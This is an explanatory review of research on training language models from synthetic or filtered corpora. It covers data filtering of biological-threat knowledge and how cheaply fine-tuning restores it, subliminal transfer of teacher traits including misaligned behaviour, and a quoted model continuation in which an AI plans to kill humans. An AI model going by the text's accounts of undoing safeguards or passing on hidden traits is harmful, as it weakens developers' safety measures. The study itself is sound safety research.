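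Teacher knowledge doesn't fully explain the gains from rewriting, since larger rewriters generally don't produce much better training text. Roberts and colleagues also ran the experiment that Kim and colleagues couldn't, by training a rewriter only on the text it would later rewrite. A model trained on their 5 billion tokens of web text alone stopped improving after three passes. They then trained a rewriter on the same tokens and used its output to train a new model of the same size. The new model beat the best model trained on the original text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Training on several versions of a fact evidently helps even when the rewriter adds no new information.

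But rewriting requires existing pages, and all these projects took theirs from the web. A developer can instead have a teacher model invent text, but then nearly everything in the corpus comes from what the teacher learned on the web. To avoid relying on either web pages or the teacher's knowledge, developers would need people to write the source text, which is affordable only for a small corpus.

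A developer who only wants a cleaner successor to today's models can have an existing web-trained model write a corpus, inspect it, and train a new model on it without using any web pages directly. The first model's web training is not in itself a reason to reject the corpus, just as people don't reject a textbook because its author once read bad books. The weakness of this approach is that the first model may pass on unwanted traits along with its skills.

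Such a developer would also want to know whether the successor can become more capable than its teacher. The model that Roberts and colleagues trained on 32 percent rewrites predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than its rewriter, with about a tenth of the training computation. On average it was still slightly worse, and it had 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter. More importantly, the other 68 percent of its training text was real. So a weak teacher doesn't set a hard limit on a model trained on a mixed corpus, but it might if the teacher had written the whole corpus.

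### Skills in the model, facts in a library

Factual recall was the phi models' main weakness, and their developers suggested adding a search engine. In principle, a small corpus could teach language and reasoning while a separate library supplied the facts. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well looking things up can substitute for training. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and set aside more text from the same source as a library. For each test question, software found the five most relevant passages in the library and added them to the prompt.

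The library could be small, since one token per parameter typically gave 91 percent of the largest improvement measured. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is 3 billion tokens, about a third of English Wikipedia. Searching documents from the model's own training corpus gave 72 to 92 percent of the benefit of searching unfamiliar ones, although new documents mattered more for models with little training.

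Retrieval couldn't effectively replace more pretraining until a model had been trained on about five tokens per parameter. Beyond that point, each token in the library replaced several training tokens, judged by the probability the model gave to the right answer. phi-1.5's corpus has 23 tokens per parameter, so a model like it should be able to benefit. On most of the multiple-choice tests, though, larger and better-trained models gained more in accuracy, so a model evidently has to be fairly capable to use the text it retrieves. Better search queries helped with factual questions but made little difference on other tasks. Singh and colleagues conclude that models still need capacity of their own, especially for reasoning.

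This is encouraging for a small corpus, but only indirectly, because both the training text and the library came from the web. The study didn't test a model that had learned its skills from textbooks. Pleias's model might work well with a library, since it often declines to answer when it doesn't know, and a refusal could trigger a search. The developer would still have to choose what goes into the library.

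### How far behind these models are

All the models in these experiments are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The best 8-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues trained scored 41 percent on MMLU. Guessing scores 25 percent, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored about 70 percent, though the scoring methods differ, so this comparison is rough. The programming tests in these studies mostly ask for short functions, and the MixtureVitae model passed 38 percent of one such set. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

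Most of that gap comes from model size, the amount of computation and the lack of extensive post-training, so it is weak evidence about written text as such. Leading developers also use synthetic text. Maini and colleagues list Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rewritten text or gaining from it. Testing whether such text could replace the web altogether would require a far larger training run without any web pages. The closest test so far is by Roberts and colleagues, who trained 22-billion-parameter models. Their model trained only on rewritten pages predicted general text less well than the one also trained on real pages.

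## Does leaving out hazardous material keep a model from knowing it?

Leaving out hazardous material mostly keeps a model from knowing it, in the small models that researchers have tested. A model whose corpus lacks text about biological threats does badly on questions about them, but its other abilities hardly suffer. However, anyone who can download the model and has the missing text can restore the knowledge by training the model on that text, for under $100 of computing. The model can also use the missing facts immediately if they appear in its prompt. These experiments all filtered existing text, so their results may not fully apply to a corpus that people or models write from scratch.

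### How much knowledge disappears

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, with and without material related to biological threats. To find this material, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the main corpus. A milder filter passed those documents to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, and deleted only the ones the classifier scored as risky. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

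The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25 percent on both versions.

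| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, choices visible | Hazardous knowledge, choices hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Strict, then mild for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Mild throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

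The filtered models did no better than guessing when the choices were hidden, but kept about half of their advantage over guessing when the choices were visible, possibly because some clues to the right answers remained after the pruning. General scores barely changed except on LAMBADA, where two of the filtered models did clearly better. The missing biology is unlikely to explain that improvement, so a difference of a point or two between these models probably means nothing.

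Anthropic got a smaller effect when it filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) first compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. They used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a classifier catches every harmful document and flags no harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harmful content, scored 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. They used the smaller model because running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

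Filtering cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not drop significantly. With a stricter filter, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell first. The unfiltered model was only 9 points better than guessing, so this experiment had little room to show a larger effect.

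Chen and colleagues also tried using Sonnet as a second check on the smaller classifier. Although the combined filter had a higher F1, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in their classifier test, and that a prompt can't capture everything that makes a text harmful. The second problem could also affect a corpus written by a teacher model, because the teacher would be working from written instructions about what to avoid. Still, avoiding a subject is probably easier than recognising every trace of it in other people's writing.

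In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the studies so far that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as a case where filtering was ineffective. Developers often don't disclose how much text they removed, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

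### Why stray sentences matter

Filtering out whole documents is a crude way to remove hazardous material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. The models they could train were too small to do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology intact.

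Their corpus consisted of educational web pages. A classifier found at least one medical token in 77 percent of the documents, often in passing, as when an article on hydroponic farming mentions salmonella. A second classifier, which judged whole documents, labelled only 18 percent of them as medical, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Deleting those documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical remarks in the rest of the corpus.

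Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. The first leaves the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The second also replaces them with a blank marker, and it removed more medical knowledge.

They report the effect as a compute slowdown, $C_f/C_u$. Here $C_f$ is the amount of computation used to train a model on filtered text, and $C_u$ is the amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles, read from a curve drawn through unfiltered models of different sizes. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for blanked tokens.

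These numbers are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the text in step with the parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. After document filtering it was comparable to one with about 330 million. (The smallest model in their series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 presumably depends on extending the curve.)

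The slowdowns are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss on medical text corresponds to a very large difference in computation. For example, if loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is computation, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a 56 percent higher loss, and a slowdown of 30 to a 19 percent higher loss.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Suppose loss on medical text falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for ordinary models and as $C^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Rathi and Radford found that $\beta$ was smaller than $\alpha$, and it follows that

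$$\frac{C_f}{C_u} \propto C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

so the slowdown keeps rising with computation for as long as both trends hold. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap on excluded subjects in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This is good news for omission, since the obvious fear was that larger models would need less text to pick up a subject.

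The filtered models also gave much worse answers, and they scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When Rathi and Radford asked one token-filtered model how adults get botulism, its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

A deliberately written corpus needs no classifier, because it contains only what its writers put there, so in principle it should do at least as well as token filtering. But medical remarks turn up in articles about farming because they are relevant there, and a writer who hasn't been warned will make them too. Small leaks matter, since even a slightly higher error rate made filtering much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens.

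Filtering was around ten times less effective when it began only after 40 percent of training. A model that starts on web data and finishes on a clean corpus is therefore likely to know much more of the hazardous material than one trained on the clean corpus from the beginning.

### The useful knowledge that goes with it

Roland and colleagues point out that someone who knows how to manufacture a vaccine knows part of what it takes to make a biological weapon. Leaving hazardous material out of a training corpus therefore tends to damage the model's useful knowledge.

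Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this when they repeated the medical experiment with models of up to a billion parameters, using the loss on correct answers to exam questions. In their largest models, filtering raised the loss about a third as much on biology questions as on medical questions, and hardly raised it on other subjects. The proportion was about the same whether they filtered documents or tokens. Rathi and Radford had found that token filtering preserves more knowledge of biology for the same reduction in medical knowledge, but that advantage is hard to see in these results.

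Filtering also requires deciding which topics belong to the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford counted virology and human physiology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy, mainly to match the topics in their medical tests. The boundary is harder to draw for real hazards. Casper and colleagues single out computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills, as a case where nobody yet knows how well filtering can work.

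A writer can leave out hazardous details more selectively than a document filter, which has to keep or discard a whole document. For example, a chapter on vaccines can explain how they train the immune system without giving the details of growing a virus. But the people best able to judge which details to leave out are experts in the dangerous subject, and they are expensive. A teacher model writing the text instead would need the same judgement.

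Roland and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive text but storing what the model learns from it in small modules added to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the software always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. Switching the module off afterwards removes most of what the model learned from those papers. In tests with an 800-million-parameter model, the method worked nearly as well as training a separate model on filtered text for each subject. A developer could keep virology switched on for vetted researchers and off for everyone else. The method should suit a deliberately written corpus particularly well, because whoever commissions a text already knows which subject it covers. It requires the developer to keep control of the model, since anyone who downloads the module can switch it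 back on.

### Putting the knowledge back

Whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge matters most for open-weight models, because their users can train them further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than unfiltered models protected by the best post-training methods they tested. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance of biological threats.

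In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps is very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat that as enough to restore the lost knowledge, and estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that computing isn't the main obstacle. The WMDP documents and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, and text that explains how to build a weapon would be harder to obtain.

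Glarou and Jaggi found a much lower figure. Their billion-parameter model, trained without medical documents, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of one novel, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. With token filtering, the model needed 230,000. The two studies measured different things, which probably explains most of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning how they are written, which takes little text, but answering the questions in *Deep Ignorance* requires knowing particular facts.

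Omission is also less durable than at least one other method. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, Glarou and Jaggi added a step that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The amount of text needed to restore its predictions rose to 2.1 million tokens, and the model lost little of its general ability. To copy this, a developer with a clean written corpus would have to collect the hazardous text after all. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models on versions of the threat-related papers that Claude had rewritten to contain errors. This gave no convincing protection and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

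Even O'Brien and colleagues' argument about scarce text fails when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids the way language models learn from sentences. They left viral proteins out of the training data and built models of up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models got worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater decline in larger models, but stayed about as good on other proteins. Training on the missing sequences, which anyone can download, restored the lost performance for under 80 dollars, even in the largest model.

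Restoring the omitted knowledge took more effort in larger models, so the effort required might become a real obstacle for much bigger ones. But omission would be easiest to reverse in the small models that a small written corpus suits.

### What a model can work out for itself

A capable model might also reconstruct what its corpus leaves out. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can combine hints from separate training documents. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that to answer questions, without seeing worked examples or reasoning step by step. Other models inferred from individual coin flips that a coin was biased, or worked out a mathematical function from pairs of numbers.

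This is a problem for anyone who removes a fact from the corpus but leaves in statements that follow from it. But the model already knew about Paris and only had to match it to a label. To reconstruct a laboratory procedure, a model would have to work out many steps it didn't know, including some that people learned only by trial and error.

The protein experiments give mixed evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some families of virus, the models mainly got worse at those families, so the remaining ones did not make up for the loss. But predicting which mutations damage a viral protein was partly recoverable without any viral data. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of the original gap. (The unfiltered model improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.)

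None of these experiments settles the question for leading models, which are far larger than the models tested and can reason at length before answering. Rathi and Radford warn that their favourable trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model learns a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data.

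### Supplying the missing page

A model whose training left out a fact can still use that fact when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, choosing questions that a layperson could answer easily with the abstract but hardly at all without it. They tested each model with and without the abstracts. Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well when given the abstract.

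Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But even the combination failed when they trained the models on threat-related text and then supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can give a model the right page could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can search by itself, combine dozens of papers and explain why an experiment failed. Rathi and Radford think filtering still has one benefit for models that run on a developer's own servers: a model that lacks the background has to reason about it at length in writing, which gives monitoring software more chances to notice. Their token-filtered models could also still learn to decline medical questions, so filtering needn't prevent a model from learning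 to refuse.

A search engine would make up for a small model's poor memory, but it can also retrieve the hazardous material left out of the corpus unless the developer restricts what it searches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that one advantage of a restricted library is that a company could open it to trusted users without training another model.

### What developers do now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats selecting training data as part of a first line of defence and considers it promising for open-weight models. It also warns that filtering a huge corpus is expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the text. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading companies had said publicly about their filtering by 2025 and found no statement that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or whether it had worked.

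Some developers of biological models have excluded viral data from training. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Reflection AI used a much more limited filter for Beam, a recent general-purpose open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed adult content and personal data from the pretraining text, but left tailored detection of individual kinds of harm to future training runs. It relies heavily on post-training instead, and reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, though refusals leave the underlying knowledge in the model.

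## Does a corpus free of harmful text give a model free of harmful output?

Cleaner training data makes harmful output rarer but does not eliminate it. Models can still assemble harmful text from harmless parts, and often do when a prompt steers them toward it. If another model wrote the corpus, the new model can also pick up that model's traits, even when the text shows no sign of them. Filters that remove toxic text also remove a lot of harmless writing by and about minority groups.

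### phi-1.5 on 86 leading prompts

phi-1.5 was an early test of the idea, because apart from filtered code its corpus was almost entirely synthetic, and Microsoft released it without any post-training to make it polite. Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts designed to draw out toxic or biased text and graded the completions by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34 and passed on 47. Llama 2 7B failed on 54 and Falcon 7B, another web-trained model, on 50. Each of those two passed on only 19, partly because they more often misunderstood the prompt.

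The gap is too wide to be luck, but its cause is unclear. Llama 2 and Falcon have five times as many parameters as phi-1.5 and a different design. Microsoft's own web-only model is the same size as phi-1.5 and would have been the fairest comparison, but Li and colleagues give no results for it on these prompts. The models that wrote the textbooks had presumably also had safety training, so phi-1.5 may have done better because it was trained on so much polite text, rather than because its training data left out the web.

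Li and colleagues also tested models on 6,541 sentences about 13 demographic groups from the ToxiGen dataset. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a model assigns lower probability to toxic sentences than to harmless ones. Because the score depends only on these probabilities, a model trained on few insults should score well regardless of how it responds to provocative prompts. Overall, they conclude that phi-1.5 is less prone to toxic output than some other base models, but not immune.

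The phi-1.5 developers illustrate the difference with a prompt in which an AI has just become self-aware and is about to say what it will do first. In Falcon's continuation, the AI plans to kill all the humans. In Llama 2's, it tries to work out what it is, which is harmless. In phi-1.5's, it tries to understand the humans' motives, and the text then turns into an explanation of theory of mind, one of the subjects covered in the model's training textbooks. The phi-1.5 continuation shows a model falling back on its corpus, but it is only one example, and the developers chose it.

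The 34 failures are harder to explain if models only repeat their training text. Li and colleagues mention prompts of the form "This category of people is inferior because". A base model continues the text it is given, and this prompt already contains the prejudice, so the model only needs enough ordinary English to make up a reason.

### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

The best controlled evidence comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections of pictures with different numbers of unsafe ones, which a classifier had flagged for things like nudity, violence or weapons. Their main collection had 7.9 million pictures, of which 96,000 were unsafe. They removed the unsafe pictures for one model and duplicated them for others. Each model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit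 something unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Training on more unsafe pictures led to more unsafe output, up to a point, but only on adversarial prompts. Removing the unsafe pictures didn't measurably reduce image quality, but most of the unsafe output remained. The model trained without any unsafe pictures still produced them for nearly a fifth of the adversarial prompts.

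To test whether the classifier had missed some unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only pictures that four different classifiers all labeled safe. The overall rate fell only to 13.6 percent. Most of their training pictures had come from other image generators, so they also tried real photographs and other images from the web, filtered the same way, which raised the rate to 23.1 percent. The lowest rate, 9.6 percent, came from replacing the component that processes the prompt with one that its developers had trained to ignore unsafe meanings. Friedrich and colleagues think that most of the remaining unsafe output comes from the image model's ability to combine things it learned from separate, harmless pictures, for example by putting a person, a knife and a red puddle together to show a stabbing.

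The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered, rather than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6 percent unsafe output in the full collection and 26.2 percent in a collection of one million. This is a problem for small corpora, because a few overlooked harmful documents make up a larger share of them. A collection of 100,000 pictures also did worse than the full one at the same proportion of unsafe pictures, possibly because it had too little variety.

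Further training can undo part of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues trained all the models a little more on a small set of attractive, safe pictures. The cleanest model's rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It was still the safest of the full-size models, but its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points, plausibly because the extra training made the models better at drawing in general, including drawing what the adversarial prompts described.

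This finding may not fully apply to text. The image model used a separate, already trained component to interpret prompts, so even the 0 percent model was not built entirely from clean data. A language model trained from scratch on clean text would have no such component. But words are at least as easy to recombine as pictures. For example, the threat "I know where your children go to school" uses only words that would be acceptable in a children's book.

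Nudity and sexual content in the output rose steeply with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. A model probably has to see naked bodies in training to draw them well, but a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary things. I expect a similar split in text, where missing facts would be hard for a model to reconstruct but insults would be easy. This fits Casper and colleagues' conclusion that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxicity. However, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that removing toxic documents does lower the risk of toxic output.

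### Traits that pass through clean text

A model that writes a training corpus can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how Cloud's team instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations.

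The original explanation depends on teacher and student starting out identical. In simplified form, suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, including a list of numbers, its output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly the output responds to each parameter. Training the student to copy this output moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore proportional to

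$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \geq 0$$

This can't be negative, so a small step of training never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer, whatever the text is about. The argument doesn't hold if the two models start from different parameters, because the same J no longer describes both. So it seemed a developer could avoid the problem by using an unrelated model as the teacher.

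That now looks too optimistic. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different starting parameters, pretraining corpora, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were copies, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any comparison student had, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and had read their pretraining text in a different order, 19 percent did, with a median rise of less than one point, although the preference rose by up to 61 points in a few students.

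Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only the frequencies in the teacher's output. In one family of models, students that were copies of the teacher still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. In another family they acquired 5 to 36 percent, so the order of the numbers must matter more there.

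Subliminal learning often fails. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. The effect was inconsistent even in Qwen. A student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But when the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, its student named that animal less often than the comparison student did.

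Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect tends to fade if the instructions at the top of the conversation differ from those used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the training instructions and in 13 percent with no instructions. The researchers also saw the effect only when they trained a small add-on to the model (LoRA), not when they trained all its parameters. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the parameters, so it probably depends on finding the right settings.

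Gisler and colleagues ran the experiment closest to writing a corpus. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a further filter removed words connected with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points, and in a separate run its preference for eagles rose by 11. Preferences for elephants and wolves rose by only 2 or 3 points, and the result for owls could have been chance. The dolphin effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

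All these students were already pretrained, whereas a model learning from a new corpus starts from random parameters. Tang and colleagues found that models from early in pretraining were poor at acquiring hidden preferences, so the first part of such a corpus may pass on little of the teacher's hidden preferences. But a model trained only on its teacher's writing will also learn many of the teacher's habits from what is plainly visible in the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model directly for bad traits. This seems sensible to me, and it's much easier with one or two teachers than with the whole web.

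### Can people vouch for a corpus by reading it?

A person reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would take about 3.3 years to read 100 million words. SYNTH has 41 billion words, fewer than its token count would normally suggest, and would take the same person about 1,370 years.

The cost of reading a corpus is less daunting than the time it takes. At 45 dollars an hour, the advertised rate for copywriters, reading costs 0.3 cents a word, or 300,000 dollars for 100 million words and 123 million dollars for SYNTH. A developer who pays people 10 cents a word to write a corpus could have somebody else read all of it for 3 percent more. A large company could afford to have even SYNTH read, if it could find 1,370 people to spend a year reading it.

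But readers disagree about what is harmful. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students which of 500 web sentences they would remove, and the students agreed on 85 percent. The researchers had picked many difficult sentences, so agreement should be higher on ordinary text. Readers also get tired, and at 250 words a minute they have no time to check whether a chemistry exercise is safe.

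Automated filters avoid the mistakes human reviewers make when tired, but they make cruder ones. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) estimates that 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the text in several web corpora is toxic, while another 3.4 to 10.6 percent discusses the same subjects responsibly. A list of banned words can't distinguish a page that encourages suicide from one about preventing it. Many classifiers were trained on single sentences and do badly on long documents, where the harm may depend on context.

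A more basic difficulty is that reading a text may not reveal its effect on a model. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5, and a person would not be able to tell them apart. Research in 2026 also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. So reading through a small corpus can rule out open instructions for a weapon, but not a hidden preference.

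### Letting the model clean its own corpus

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes using models to clean a corpus in several rounds. A developer trains a model on the corpus, has it score every document against written rules, and discards the documents that break them. The developer then repeats this with a new model trained on the remaining documents. The process stops when a model flags nothing in the corpus it was trained on, which must happen eventually because each round can only remove documents. People then check a random sample of the final corpus, which Young argues is much easier than inspecting the inside of a model.

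If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, the fraction left after n rounds is

$$(1-p)^{n}$$

If each round removes 80 percent of the harmful text, three rounds would leave less than 1 percent. Young presents a constant removal rate as a weak assumption, since the models don't have to get better at filtering. I think it's a strong one, because a model that filters only as well as the last one will probably miss the same text. The second round only helps if the new model detects harmful text that the last one missed. Young hopes it will, because harmful text should stand out more to a model trained on clean text, but concedes that such a model might instead lose the ability to recognise harm. Nobody had tested this when Young wrote, and the final corpus would in any case be only as good as the rules.

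Young also raises the problem that Friedrich and colleagues found with images. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics guide might each pass review and still be dangerous together. Repeated cleaning could even concentrate this risk, because it keeps the documents that look harmless on their own.

As for the price in capability, Young gives a bound on how much useful text survives:

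$$K \geq 1 - S\,\frac{|B|}{|U|}$$

K is the share of useful documents kept, S is the share of harmful documents removed, |U| is the number of useful documents, and |B| is the number that are both useful and harmful. If 2 percent of useful documents are also harmful, removing 90 percent of the harmful documents removes at most 1.8 percent of the useful ones. This holds only if the filter never discards a harmless document and removes useful harmful documents at no higher a rate than useless harmful ones. Real filters routinely discard harmless documents, and they do this much more often to some people's writing than to others'.

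### Whose writing gets removed

A 2021 study examined C4, a web corpus whose developers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. The study found, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), that blocking pornography this way also reduced the amount of text connected with LGBTQ+ people and of text in African American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification made models worse at predicting text in general, and disproportionately worse for African American English and text containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". This is probably because the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers contain many toxic examples with those features, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect or the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

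Newer filters haven't solved the problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language, their term for the variety, than the English associated with white Americans. By their count, the C4 word list removed about 8 percent of all documents, but 37 percent of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language. The classifier is unreliable, since native speakers found no features of the variety in more than half the documents they checked. However, the text the list removed was more often offensive or stereotyped than the text it kept.

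Stranisci and colleagues found the same pattern for the subject matter of text. They took web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, and compared how often each filter flagged sentences mentioning different groups. C4's word list flagged 77 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61 percent of those that mentioned women and 47 percent of those that mentioned men. Two students would have kept 88.5 percent of the filter-flagged sentences they read, but we can't infer how often filters are wrong in general from two readers and a sample full of hard cases.

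Writing a corpus from scratch avoids the filter, but it can easily lead to the same result. In the study by Deas and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, had the least African American Language, at 9 documents in a million. A lightly filtered corpus had about 200 times that share. A library of synthetic textbooks would probably have even less than FineWeb-Edu, because textbooks are hardly ever written in dialect. Old books don't solve the problem either, as talkie's prejudices show.

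A developer who commissions text can at least include what is missing. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested were less likely to remove transcripts of everyday African American conversation than song lyrics or social media posts, but few such transcripts are available online. At 10 cents a word, a million words of new conversation would cost $100,000. Deas and colleagues want speakers of African American English to help choose the text, partly because much of the web text treated as examples of the dialect is song lyrics or posts from corporate social media accounts.

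## Can a model that has never seen harmful text recognise it and refuse?

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject its corpus left out, because the whole subject is unfamiliar. A model that has rarely seen harmful conduct, such as insults or deceit, has more trouble recognising it, because people insult and deceive each other in ordinary words. The main experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters trained on filtered web text, so applying their results to a corpus written from scratch is partly guesswork.

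### Why a model might need to know about harm

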